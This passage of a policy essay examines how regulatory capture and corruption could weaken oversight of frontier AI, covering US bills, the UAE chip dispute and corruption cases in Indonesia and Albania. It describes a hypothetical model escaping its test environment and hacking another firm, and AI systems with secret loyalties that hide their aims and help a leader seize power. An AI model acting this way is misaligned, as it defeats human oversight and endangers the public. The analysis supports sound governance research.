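| Federal model testing | Commerce Secretary or president | None; voluntary | Fewer published reports |
| Export controls on chips and models | President | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Government contracts | Head of the buying department or president | Only as a supplier to government | Some contract notices, few for classified work |
| California's SB 53 | Voters, for the attorney general | None; fines only | Missing safety frameworks, but not hidden incidents |
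| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Voters, for the attorney general; governor, for the financial regulator | None; fines only | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes, in the EU market | An absence of decisions and fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers, through budget and organisation | None; voluntary | Fewer published evaluations |
| China's registration rules | Communist Party leadership | Yes | Little beyond gaps in the public register |

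### The bills before Congress

Two US federal proposals would make some of this compulsory, but neither had become law by early December 2026. The more advanced is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July with Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend a model, including one that a developer uses only internally.

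The July text gave most of the other powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would write the rules, receive the incident reports and license the auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Commerce Secretary alone would choose the Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, notes that every other under secretary in the department needs Senate confirmation. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had authorised $100 million a year for CAISSI and special pay for technical experts. The July bill created the new office in a single line of the definitions and authorised no money for it.

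According to the same post, the Under Secretary could raise but not lower the threshold at which the law applies to a model, then 10^26 computing operations. A captured official could therefore lawfully exempt a favoured developer by raising the threshold, and an honest successor would need Congress to lower it again.

The July bill would also have displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, which relies on the sponsors' summary. The bill dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower protection, although employees could still report confidentially. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to both features, which would have weakened state officials, who don't answer to the president, and made it riskier for employees to tell federal officials what they know.

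Revisions in November 2026 deal with several of these weaknesses. The Senate would confirm the head of the new office, the government would assign evaluators to developers, officials could issue corrective orders, and stronger state laws would remain in force.

Senate confirmation would make it harder to install a crony, but it would not stop the president from dismissing an honest official. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a law that protected the single director of a powerful agency from dismissal at will. A president could also leave the post to an acting head, as CAISI's recent history suggests. An auditor chosen by the developer has a reason to please it. Having the government assign auditors would remove that reason, but the official who assigns them could send the most lenient one to a friend. Assigning auditors by lottery would make this harder.

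The other proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined on 19 November. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. It would set a minimum and let states go further, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so it is too early to say who would appoint the officials or how easily a president could remove them. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed in October that NIST set standards and that government and outside groups test models continuously. Her staff had left decisions about enforcement for later, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal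 testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### One violation, five links

Suppose an unreleased model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's computers. Its developer tells nobody and keeps using the model for its own research. If the FRONTIER Act were law, this would count as a critical safety incident, and five things would have to happen before the government could stop it.

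Someone has to detect the incident. The developer should report it, but if it doesn't, officials depend on an employee, the victim or an outside researcher. Congress has found such information hard to get by asking. In August 2026, dozens of its members demanded details of recent security lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies replied, but neither was as open as the members had asked, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

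Officials in the Under Secretary's office then decide whether the report deserves action. They could dismiss the episode as a planned test. If they recommend action, the Commerce Secretary has to sign an order. The developer can then ask a judge to suspend the order. To enforce it, inspectors must confirm that the developer has switched off a model that nobody outside the company can see, and government lawyers must seek penalties if it hasn't.

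A network that wants to protect the developer needs to capture only one of the five links in a government check: detection, decision, order, court or enforcement. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each link, independently of the others. The chance that it captures none is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the check fails about 41 per cent of the time even though the officials at each link are very likely to be honest.

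If checks fail independently, adding a second lowers the chance that all of them fail from 41 per cent to 17 per cent (0.41 × 0.41), and adding a third lowers it to 7 per cent.

| Number of checks | All links independent | One prosecutor shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 17% | 21% |
| 3 | 7% | 14% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | 10% |

The last column assumes that every check relies on the same prosecutor for enforcement. Capturing that prosecutor disables them all, so the chance of total failure stays at or above 10 per cent however many agencies Congress creates. Kuchma's determination to keep his General Prosecutor fits this pattern.

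It can be worse if one person appoints several of the officials responsible for these checks, because that person can replace them all. A president who wanted to protect a developer could replace the Under Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the Attorney General. The replacements would appear independent of each other, but all three would have been chosen to protect the developer. Federal testing, export controls and procurement are formally separate checks in the United States, but they come close to being a single check when a corrupt network includes the president.

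The 10 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation makes the checks look safer than they are because it assumes that a network picks its targets at random. A real network would look for the cheapest way to disable each check, as Montesinos did when he bought only three of the five votes on a Supreme Court panel. The calculation also treats all checks as equally strong. A state that can fine a developer $1 million does not replace a federal official who can shut down its model, so only one of three checks on paper may be able to stop a developer, with the others able only to embarrass it.

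### One strong regulator or several weaker ones

Obernolte and his cosponsors want national standards so that developers don't face different rules in each state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Expertise is a stronger reason for centralising. Few people can test a frontier model, and they are expensive to hire. If the well-equipped institute in IFP's estimate costs $84 million a year, three states that each built one would spend $252 million a year, partly to repeat the same tests. Some tests also need secrets that states don't have. An aide to Cantwell's committee gave the example of checking whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon, which may take national-security expertise. A federal order also applies in every state, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving its servers to another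 state.

Capture is the main reason to keep several regulators. The lawyer Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework on frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding federal standards that states could exceed. They were more concerned about weak rules than corrupt officials, but this design would protect against corrupt officials too, because an elected attorney general in California, for example, does not depend on whoever has captured the Commerce Department.

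Overlap also has drawbacks. Each agency may assume that another is dealing with a problem, and any office that can stop a developer could also be used to extort one or to attack a rival. Courts limit the risk of such abuse. Under the same assumptions as before, a network that wanted to suspend an innocent company's model would need to control the decision, the order and the judge, and would have a one in a thousand chance of getting all three. Where no judge is involved, as with the June export order, it would need only the first two, and the chance would rise to one in a hundred. If both officials answer to the same person, the chance is closer to one in ten.

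A country may be able to get much of the benefit of overlap without building several full regulators. Suppose it keeps one regulator but adds a second, independent body that can detect violations. Detection then fails only if a network captures both, which happens 1 per cent of the time. This change alone lowers the overall chance of failure only from 41 to 35 per cent, because the other four links can still fail.

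If the second body could also publish what it finds, the public would know when officials failed to act on a file, and judges and prosecutors would know that others had seen the evidence. If that halved the chance of capturing each of the other four links, to 5 per cent, the check would fail 19 per cent of the time, almost as rarely as two complete and independent regulators. The size of the effect is a guess, but Channel N had this kind of influence in Peru.

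CAISI could not act as an independent check at present, because it belongs to the same department as the officials it would have to expose and has stopped publishing. The British institute could do some of this work, but only for models that developers agree to show it. Within the United States, the closest thing to an independent check is state laws that require developers to publish their safety plans and protect employees who speak up. Congress could add a federal tester with a legal right to publish its results without a cabinet secretary's approval.

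## Private gains from government decisions about AI

A network that binds officials to it by sharing illicit gains needs a source of those gains. Ukraine's rulers used privatised property, and Montesinos used a secret budget. Government decisions about AI could supply much more, because a single signed decision can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a company.

In April 2025, the US government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders, and its shares fell about 7 per cent the next day. Licences are also valuable to buyers. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), five Democratic senators valued the 35,000 AI chips that the government had approved for one Emirati company at over a billion dollars. A bribe of 1 per cent of that sum would equal about fifty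 years' salary for a senior US official.

Local officials control land and electricity. In an illustrative case, 100 acres of farmland worth $2 million might sell for $100 million if a county board rezones them for a data centre and the utility promises a grid connection. Government contracts are another source of income. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. An official who knows that a restriction is coming can also make money by having a relative sell shares, though the broker's record of the trade would be evidence.

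Four questions help to tell whether a gain of this kind binds an official to a ruler:

1. Did the official, or someone close to the official, gain from the decision?
2. Was the gain illegal?
3. Does someone hold evidence of it?
4. Does that person control whether prosecutors act?

If the gain was legal, the official can lose the reward but can't be punished for taking it. If it was illegal, nobody can use it as a threat without proof. A blackmailer who has proof but no influence over prosecutors can threaten to publish it but can't promise protection from prosecution. The same person can offer the official both money and protection, as Montesinos did, only if all four answers are yes.

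### The United Arab Emirates, World Liberty Financial and Nvidia chips

Donald Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, now Trump's envoy to the Middle East, and Witkoff's sons. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that investors tied to the United Arab Emirates had secretly agreed, four days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49 per cent of the company for $500 million. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan was involved in the purchase, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). He is the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president, and the chair of G42, the country's main AI company.

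*American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority, cites press accounts that the buyers paid at least $187 million up front to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to the Witkoff family. G42's chief executive and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board. The report lists ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE. The table below shows the decisions about chips and the main events of the dispute.

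| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Reported signing of the deal for 49 per cent of World Liberty |
| 31 March 2025 | A US government committee clears G42's investment in Cerebras, an American AI chip company |
| May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX, an Emirati investment company, will use its digital dollar, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department rescinds a Biden-era rule that would have capped the UAE's chip imports |
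| 14 May 2025 | The two governments announce a preliminary agreement on 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department authorises the sale of 35,000 Nvidia chips to G42 |
| 31 January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals the stake |
| 23 June 2026 | Five Democratic senators ask Republican committee chairmen to hold hearings |
| 10 July 2026 | The Commerce Department lets the UAE government and approved companies receive AI chips without a licence |
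| 5 August 2026 | Senator Elizabeth Warren asks the Commerce Secretary for his department's analysis of the risks |
| October 2026 | A shareholder in a rival company sues Trump and World Liberty |
| November 2026 | Trump defends his sons' business, and the White House and the company again deny a conflict of interest |

The chip decisions are on the public record. World Liberty has confirmed that it sold a stake. Its spokesman, David Wachsman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company made the deal because it "was what was best for our company". The Wall Street Journal is the source for the deal's price, date and secrecy.

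How much Trump himself received is less clear. Warren (2026), in *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, put his gain from the deal at $263 million. Unchained's *The President Made $1 Billion From Crypto* found that his financial disclosure listed over $196 million in revenue at a holding company, "reportedly tied to an Abu Dhabi investment". The two figures may not count the same payments. The stake was only part of the family's crypto income. Reuters' *Inside the Trump family's global crypto cash machine* estimated that crypto sales brought the family over $800 million in the first half of 2025, much of it from abroad.

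Democrats allege that the investment influenced the chip decisions. Warren called it "corruption, plain and simple". The minority report says only that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. In a letter about the deal, House Oversight Democrats stressed that the administration agreed to sell chips directly to G42 only after Sheikh Tahnoon had gone into business with the president.

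The White House and the company reject this. Wachsman called any claim of a link between the deal and the chips "100% false" and said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had any role in the deal. White House officials said that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. The White House counsel said that Trump took no part in business deals that would affect his constitutional duties, and that Witkoff kept out of official matters that could affect his own finances. A person close to Witkoff said he had not taken part in the G42 negotiations but had been briefed on them. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026) reported that Trump said in November 2026 that he knew little about the company and could not tell his sons to stop running it. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that a Democratic lawmaker questioned the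 timing of the deal later that month, and that the company and the White House denied any conflict of interest.

*Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (Henderson, 2026) reports that a lawsuit accuses Trump and World Liberty of "corruptly profiting" from more than $2 billion in UAE-linked deals, in violation of the Constitution. The plaintiff owns shares in Circle, which issues a digital dollar that competes with World Liberty's. World Liberty replied that it follows all US laws. The Constitution forbids federal office-holders to accept payments from foreign states without the consent of Congress, but the courts have never settled how far this ban applies to a president's businesses. In January 2021, the Supreme Court ordered the suits from Trump's first term dismissed as moot because he had left office.

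### How much the timing proves

The chip approvals came after the investment, but that doesn't prove that one was given in exchange for the other. Suppose that one in five investments in a minister's family business is a bribe, and that an investor who bribes the minister always gets the decision he wants. If honest investors would get the same decision 70 per cent of the time, a favourable decision raises the chance of bribery only from 20 to 26 per cent. If honest investors would get it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 71 per cent. The timing is therefore strong evidence of bribery only if the decision was unlikely without the investment.

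In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip sales to the UAE and to a Saudi company on the same day. Nobody has reported a Saudi stake in World Liberty on the scale of the Emirati one. This suggests that the administration wanted to sell chips to rich Gulf allies in general, though the comparison is imperfect because the Trump family also has property deals in Saudi Arabia.

The July 2026 decision is harder to explain as general policy. It put the UAE in a group of countries that get the most favourable treatment under US export rules. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the UAE would be the only member outside the multilateral agreements that supplier countries use to coordinate export controls, and that Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group. Warren's August letter cites a Politico report that the administration overruled career staff who had warned that the technology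 could reach China.

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified easing the controls by citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner, its support for Operation Epic Fury (the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February) and its commitment to prevent misuse of the technology. Warren's letter itself cites a Wall Street Journal article whose headline called the chips a reward for supporting the war. American companies with operations in the UAE, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, also no longer need licences for AI chips there.

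Lawyers also found the rule narrower than many reports suggested. It keeps the licensing requirement but widens the exceptions, and the bureau has to approve recipients by name, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that only two Emirati groups, G42 and its affiliate Core42, have this approval, and that it expires in April 2027 unless the bureau acts. MGX still has to apply for licences, but its applications get favourable treatment. Sheikh Tahnoon's company is still one of the rule's main beneficiaries.

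Messages between the negotiators, or testimony under oath about what the buyers expected, would be much better evidence than the dates. Democrats have asked for both documents and testimony. In February a House Democrat wrote to the US attorney for Delaware about the deal (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). In August two more wrote to the Commerce Secretary (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests*, 2026). All three belong to the minority party, which can't call hearings or issue subpoenas by itself.

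The president's family clearly gained, which answers the first of the four questions. Nobody has shown that the gain was illegal. The federal law that bars officials from handling matters in which they have a financial interest does not apply to the president. Bribery law does, but it requires proof of an exchange. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity also limits the evidence prosecutors could use to show why a president made an official decision.

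The buyers and the company hold the records of the deal but do not control US prosecutors. The president has authority over the Justice Department, so he could protect himself from prosecution if the allegation were true, but that would not give him leverage over anyone else. To gain leverage over the officials who approved the chips, someone would need evidence that those officials had committed crimes, and there is no public sign that they did. The officials had a simpler reason to comply, since the president can dismiss their superiors.

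The buyers might conceivably have leverage over the president, because they know what the two sides said to each other. But a threat to reveal the deal is much less effective now that newspapers have published the price, and Trump has already faced the embarrassment without giving up the business.

### Indonesia's temporary national data centre

Indonesian investigators acted against the officials who ran a tender. The government rented a temporary national data centre while it built a permanent one. In June 2024, a ransomware attack on the temporary centre disrupted immigration checks at airports and the work of more than 200 public bodies. Most of the data at the affected site had no backup.

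Prosecutors in Central Jakarta opened an investigation in March 2025 and named five suspects that May. Three had worked at the communications ministry, including a former director general, and two at private companies. The prosecutors alleged that officials had steered contracts to one company between 2020 and 2024 in return for kickbacks. The project's budget over those years was about 958 billion rupiah ($58 million). Prosecutors also linked the attack to the tender, which had not required the data protection that the national cyber agency advised. Indonesian prosecutors name suspects before a trial, so no court had yet ruled on these allegations.

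If the charges are true, the officials profited illegally and the prosecutors have the evidence. The prosecutors made that evidence public, so it can no longer be used to threaten the officials. A ruler who wanted obedient officials would have kept it secret.

One prosecution doesn't rule out blackmail, though, because a ruler may charge some officials to frighten others. Indonesia's president can dismiss the attorney general at will. In 2023, a court had already sentenced the man who was communications minister for most of this period to 15 years in prison, but that was over a separate mobile phone tower project, and he was not among the five suspects in the data-centre case. His party had broken with the president over the next election, and some of its supporters called his prosecution political, which the government denied. To test for selective enforcement, an investigator would have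 to compare officials from parties in and out of favour who had committed similar offences, but nobody has a list of the offences that prosecutors ignored.

### Albania and the agency behind Diella

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a cabinet post to an AI system called Diella, which began as a chatbot on the government's website. He presented it as a way to keep corruption out of public procurement. Three months later, anti-corruption prosecutors took action against the leaders of the agency that built Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI).

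On 16 December 2025 the court imposed restrictions on eight people, including house arrest for the agency's director and her deputy, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Politiko reported that two businessmen, one of whom the press has linked to organised crime, escaped arrest. Prosecutors accused them of using violence to keep competitors out of tenders. According to Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025), the agency's leaders allegedly worked with criminal intermediaries and "elements of law enforcement" to control tenders and intimidate people.

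Alfa Press' *"Wine boxes" filled with 100, 200 and 500 euro banknotes* (2026) reports that a special court froze assets belonging to several of the accused in April 2026, which required only reasonable suspicion, not proof of guilt. By August the allegations included kickbacks as well as rigged tenders, and IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described the case as an investigation.

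None of the allegations concern Diella's decisions, and accounts differ on whether it makes any. Charter97 (2026) cites the German Council on Foreign Relations, which found in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. Eight months later, IntelliNews reported that Rama said Diella would eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. Either way, people at the agency bought its equipment and hired its contractors, and using software that can't be bribed doesn't prevent those people from taking bribes.

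The alleged role of law-enforcement officers makes Albania the closest of these cases to a mafia state. If police officers knew about the rigged tenders and protected the people behind them, a small group could offer the agency's leaders money and safety. The arrangement would have covered one agency, much like the single-ministry racket that Madlovics and Magyar describe.

But that group did not control the prosecutors. Albania set up its special prosecution office (SPAK) in a justice reform that the European Union and the United States supported, and the prime minister doesn't choose its head. In August 2026 SPAK brought new accusations against Belinda Balluku, until recently Rama's deputy prime minister, according to Tirana Times' *SPAK Brings New Charges Against Former Deputy PM Balluku* (2026). She has denied wrongdoing. Albania also wants to join the EU, and shutting SPAK down would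 put that at risk.

### Shares, jobs, campaign money and lobbying

Most of the private money around AI policy reaches officials and politicians lawfully. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. Sacks had sold some holdings, and White House ethics waivers let him work on AI policy while keeping others. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that the claim of a conflict of interest was false.

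Officials can also hope for a job later. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute that tests frontier models when he was British prime minister, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. He said he would give the money to charity, and the rules forbade him to lobby the government for them. Nothing suggests he did either company a favour in office. But a tester who sees such appointments may think about her own next job while writing a report on a developer.

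Campaign money has grown fastest. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stricter rules. Spending on lobbying is smaller. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each.

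The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig calls the effect of such money *dependence corruption*. In *Republic, Lost* (2011) he argues that the framers of the US Constitution wanted Congress to depend on the people alone. Candidates now also depend on the few donors who can pay for a campaign, and they need these donors before they face the voters. A member of Congress who spends hours every day asking for money learns what donors like to hear, and she may drop a bill before anyone asks her to. Congress then comes to serve people it was not meant to serve, even though no one has made a deal and everyone involved may be honest.

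Richard Hasen, an election-law scholar, objected that Lessig was really complaining about inequality, because donors have more influence than other citizens, and that calling it corruption adds little. The dispute matters in American courts, which let Congress limit campaign money to prevent corruption but not to make influence more equal. It matters less for AI safety, because a legislator who fears losing donors may never vote to create a strong regulator, whether or not that is called corruption.

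Lawful ties reward compliance, but they don't expose officials to blackmail or prosecution. Sacks's investments appeared in a newspaper and his waivers are public documents, so nobody can threaten to reveal them. An official who gives up a lawful reward loses only that reward, so he is likely to desert a failing ruler sooner than an insider who fears punishment for past crimes. A rival can also openly make a better offer, as Anthropic's donation illustrates.

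Such ties also let a company support hundreds of candidates at once without filming any of them or trusting them with a secret. The recipients have little reason to defect, since they have committed no crime that a later government could punish. Prosecutors can seldom intervene. In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main federal bribery law for state and local officials does not cover rewards they receive after an official act without a prior agreement. A county commissioner who rezones land for a data centre and later gets a well-paid job from its owner may therefore have broken no federal bribery law.

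A lawful tie can make an official vulnerable if they hide it. Someone who leaves a shareholding off a disclosure form may have committed an offence, and a superior who notices can choose whether to report it. Complicated disclosure rules make such mistakes more common, which gives more power to whoever decides which ones to punish. The staff of an AI regulator would then be subject to Ledeneva's suspended punishment.

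### Which cases show the full bond

The table applies the four questions to each case, with Montesinos's Peru for comparison.

| Case | Was there a gain? | Was it illegal? | Who holds evidence? | Does the holder control prosecution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru under Montesinos | Yes | Yes | Montesinos | Largely, through the judges he paid |
| UAE and World Liberty | Yes, for the president's family | Alleged and denied | The buyers and the company; much is public | No, but the president has authority over federal prosecutors |
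| Indonesia's data centre | Alleged | Yes, if proved | Prosecutors | Yes, and they brought a case |
| Albania's AKSHI | Alleged | Yes, if proved | Special prosecutors, and perhaps some police | The prosecutors do, and they acted |
| Lawful ties | Yes | No | Anyone who reads the disclosures | Makes no difference |

None of the AI cases shows the full mafia-state bond. In the Indonesian and Albanian cases, prosecutors used the evidence to pursue cases instead of keeping it to extract obedience. In the American case, the money reportedly went to the family of the person at the top, and no evidence suggests that anyone used past crimes to control the officials below him.

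These cases are a poor sample, however, because the public learns about illegal gains mainly when an investigator or journalist exposes them. A bond that worked would lead to no charges and probably no news coverage. Before December 2025, an outsider would have seen AKSHI as an award-winning digital agency running ordinary tenders. The absence of a known case in the US Commerce Department is therefore only weak evidence that none exists, particularly since its licence files are confidential. An inspector general with access to those files could learn more by checking whether the officials who approved the most valuable licences had unexplained income, and whether anyone above them knew and kept quiet.

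## What changes when AI can do the work of officials and police

A ruler pays or blackmails officials because he needs their work. Montesinos needed judges to sign rulings and legislators to vote, and Orbán may have given up power partly because he could not count on the police to defend him. If AI systems could do the work of officials and police and obeyed only the ruler, he would have much less reason to pay or blackmail anyone.

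Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers, any of whom can refuse an order or leak it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that once machines can replace these people, one person or a small group could seize a country without winning over anybody else, even in an established democracy. The paper was published by Forethought, a research institute that studies how advanced AI could change society.

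"Coup" here includes an *executive coup*, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one by one. In an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson called Hungary perhaps the best recent example of a country moving in that direction. With obedient automated police, Orbán would not have had to wonder whether anyone would defend him after he lost.

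### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

The paper identifies three risk factors. One is *singular loyalty*, in which an AI workforce puts obedience to one leader or small group above law and office. A leader could demand this openly, arguing that soldiers have always obeyed the commander-in-chief and military robots should too. Davidson told AXRP he wasn't confident that US law as written would forbid this, although he thought it would go against the intention of the Constitution. Careless design could have the same result. If engineers train a system to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first, it may obey the president when the two conflict.

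An AI system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for someone else. The paper argues that a senior executive at an AI developer is the person most likely to arrange this. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, an executive could have them pass the loyalty on to each new generation, with few employees left to notice. By 2025, researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the paper described that deception as basic and easy to discover.

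*Exclusive access* means a few people can use much more capable AI than anyone else. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the ones that are best at hacking or weapons design. A leader with sole access to such a model would get better political and legal advice than any opponent could, including on how to get loyal systems adopted elsewhere.

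Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent and called the number "very made up".

### How far AI had come by late 2026

The authors assumed AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote. It would outperform the best human experts at strategy, public administration, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, and control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They thought it plausible that such AI would arrive within five or ten years. They also cited a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1.

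By late 2026 AI could do a good deal of an official's desk work. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person and then tests whether AI can complete it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's original results, the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models were still improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research. Progress has been clearest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Comparing ten years of tenders or tracing payments through a bank's records is similar work.

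Models did worse at tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, Newsroom America reports, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics. Judgements about which minister is about to defect, or whether a crowd will go home if the police wait, are much harder to check than work in those fields.

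These limits may not last. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to forecast that AI would probably be able to replace a developer's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed it down.

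None of these results concern physical work, so a ruler may be able to automate a prosecutor's office years before he can automate the riot police. Refusal by police officers facing a crowd, the kind he fears most, would be among the last to disappear.

### The last officials worth paying

In a mafia state, the ruler binds officials to him by sharing illicit rents. A ruler with AI that reliably obeyed him would not have to share them. He would also run less risk of exposure, because every official bound to him knows something about him, as Montesinos's bookkeeper did. He would not have to pay software every month or worry about it testifying, as an official might to save his career, although investigators could still use its records against him.

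Forethought adds that a leader who needed human allies to take power could replace them with AI afterwards. Stead and Hobbs note in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that chief executives also depend on boards and senior colleagues, and that loyal AI could weaken those people's hold over them.

The bond could matter most before that point, while people must still approve the systems that will later replace officials. Suppose a president wants AI to decide which criminal cases to open or drop. He needs approval from a procurement chief, a security tester, a legal adviser and a minister, a group small enough to bind. They might ask for no more than the usual bribe, since on paper they are approving a case-management system. Once the system is running, the president no longer needs the thousands of prosecutors who could have refused him.

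If the four officials understood what they were selling, they could charge far more. Each can block the whole project, much as each of Peru's big television channels could spoil Montesinos's control of the news. If the system is worth 100 to the president and he already has three approvals, the fourth official can demand almost 100. But she can sell her approval only once, while the owner of Channel 4 could raise his price as the next election approached.

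### Promises that officials should stop believing

An official who approves an AI system that can do the work of officials and police may make herself unnecessary to the ruler. In Myerson's model, supporters can trust a ruler because together they could bring him down. If his machines can defeat any challenger, they no longer have that power, so they have little reason to trust his promises about the years after deployment.

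The desertion formula gives an idea of how much this could matter. The insider with a criminal past expected future rents (*G*) of 6, stood to lose 4 if he deserted and the regime survived (*D*), and obeyed until the chance of collapse reached 83 per cent. If he expects the ruler to replace him, and so expects rents of only 1, his threshold falls to (1 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 10 − 8), or 71 per cent.

The insider might fear more than a loss of income, because he remains a witness after the ruler stops needing his help. If he expects the ruler to turn on him, *G* becomes negative. At −3, he obeys only while the chance of collapse is below 33 per cent, even if nobody offers him a pardon. A ruler would therefore want officials to learn about their replacement as late as possible.

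Surveillance has the opposite effect, because it makes desertion more dangerous. The loss of 4 could represent a 40 per cent chance that the regime catches a deserter, multiplied by a punishment of 10. If AI that reads messages and tracks phones raises the chance to 90 per cent, *D* rises to 9. The table shows the thresholds, assuming that the police officer's small rents fall from 0.5 to zero.

| Official | Expects future rents | Expects replacement | Expects replacement and is under close surveillance |
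|---|---|---|---|
| Insider with a criminal past | 83% | 71% | 83% |
| The same insider, offered a pardon | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Police officer outside the rents | 31% | 29% | 47% |

In this example, surveillance restores all the obedience the ruler lost from insiders. It affects the police officer even more. She becomes much more obedient, although she gets nothing for it. If Madlovics and Magyar are right that Hungary's police had no stake in the regime, surveillance is one way a ruler could have made up for that without paying them.

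The calculation assumes that someone will arrest the deserters. As long as people make the arrests, surveillance depends on the police whose loyalty is in doubt, and *D* falls if they hesitate. The regime also has to act in time. The search of Captain Szabó's home in Hungary punished him but did not stop anyone from reading his account.

### Cheap detection and blackmail

AI that can search bank records, messages and camera footage would also increase police capacity. In Choy's model, very high police capacity favours blackmail. The model covers policing in general, so applying it to AI is an inference.

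In the earlier example, blackmail earned the ruler 1.4 less than deterrence when detection was moderately expensive and 0.8 more when it was very cheap. If AI made detection free, blackmail would earn 46 and deterrence 45, a difference of 1. Most of the change therefore comes when detection goes from moderately expensive to very cheap. A state that already watches its citizens cheaply would gain little more from AI, but one that now finds deterrence more profitable could be tempted to switch to blackmail.

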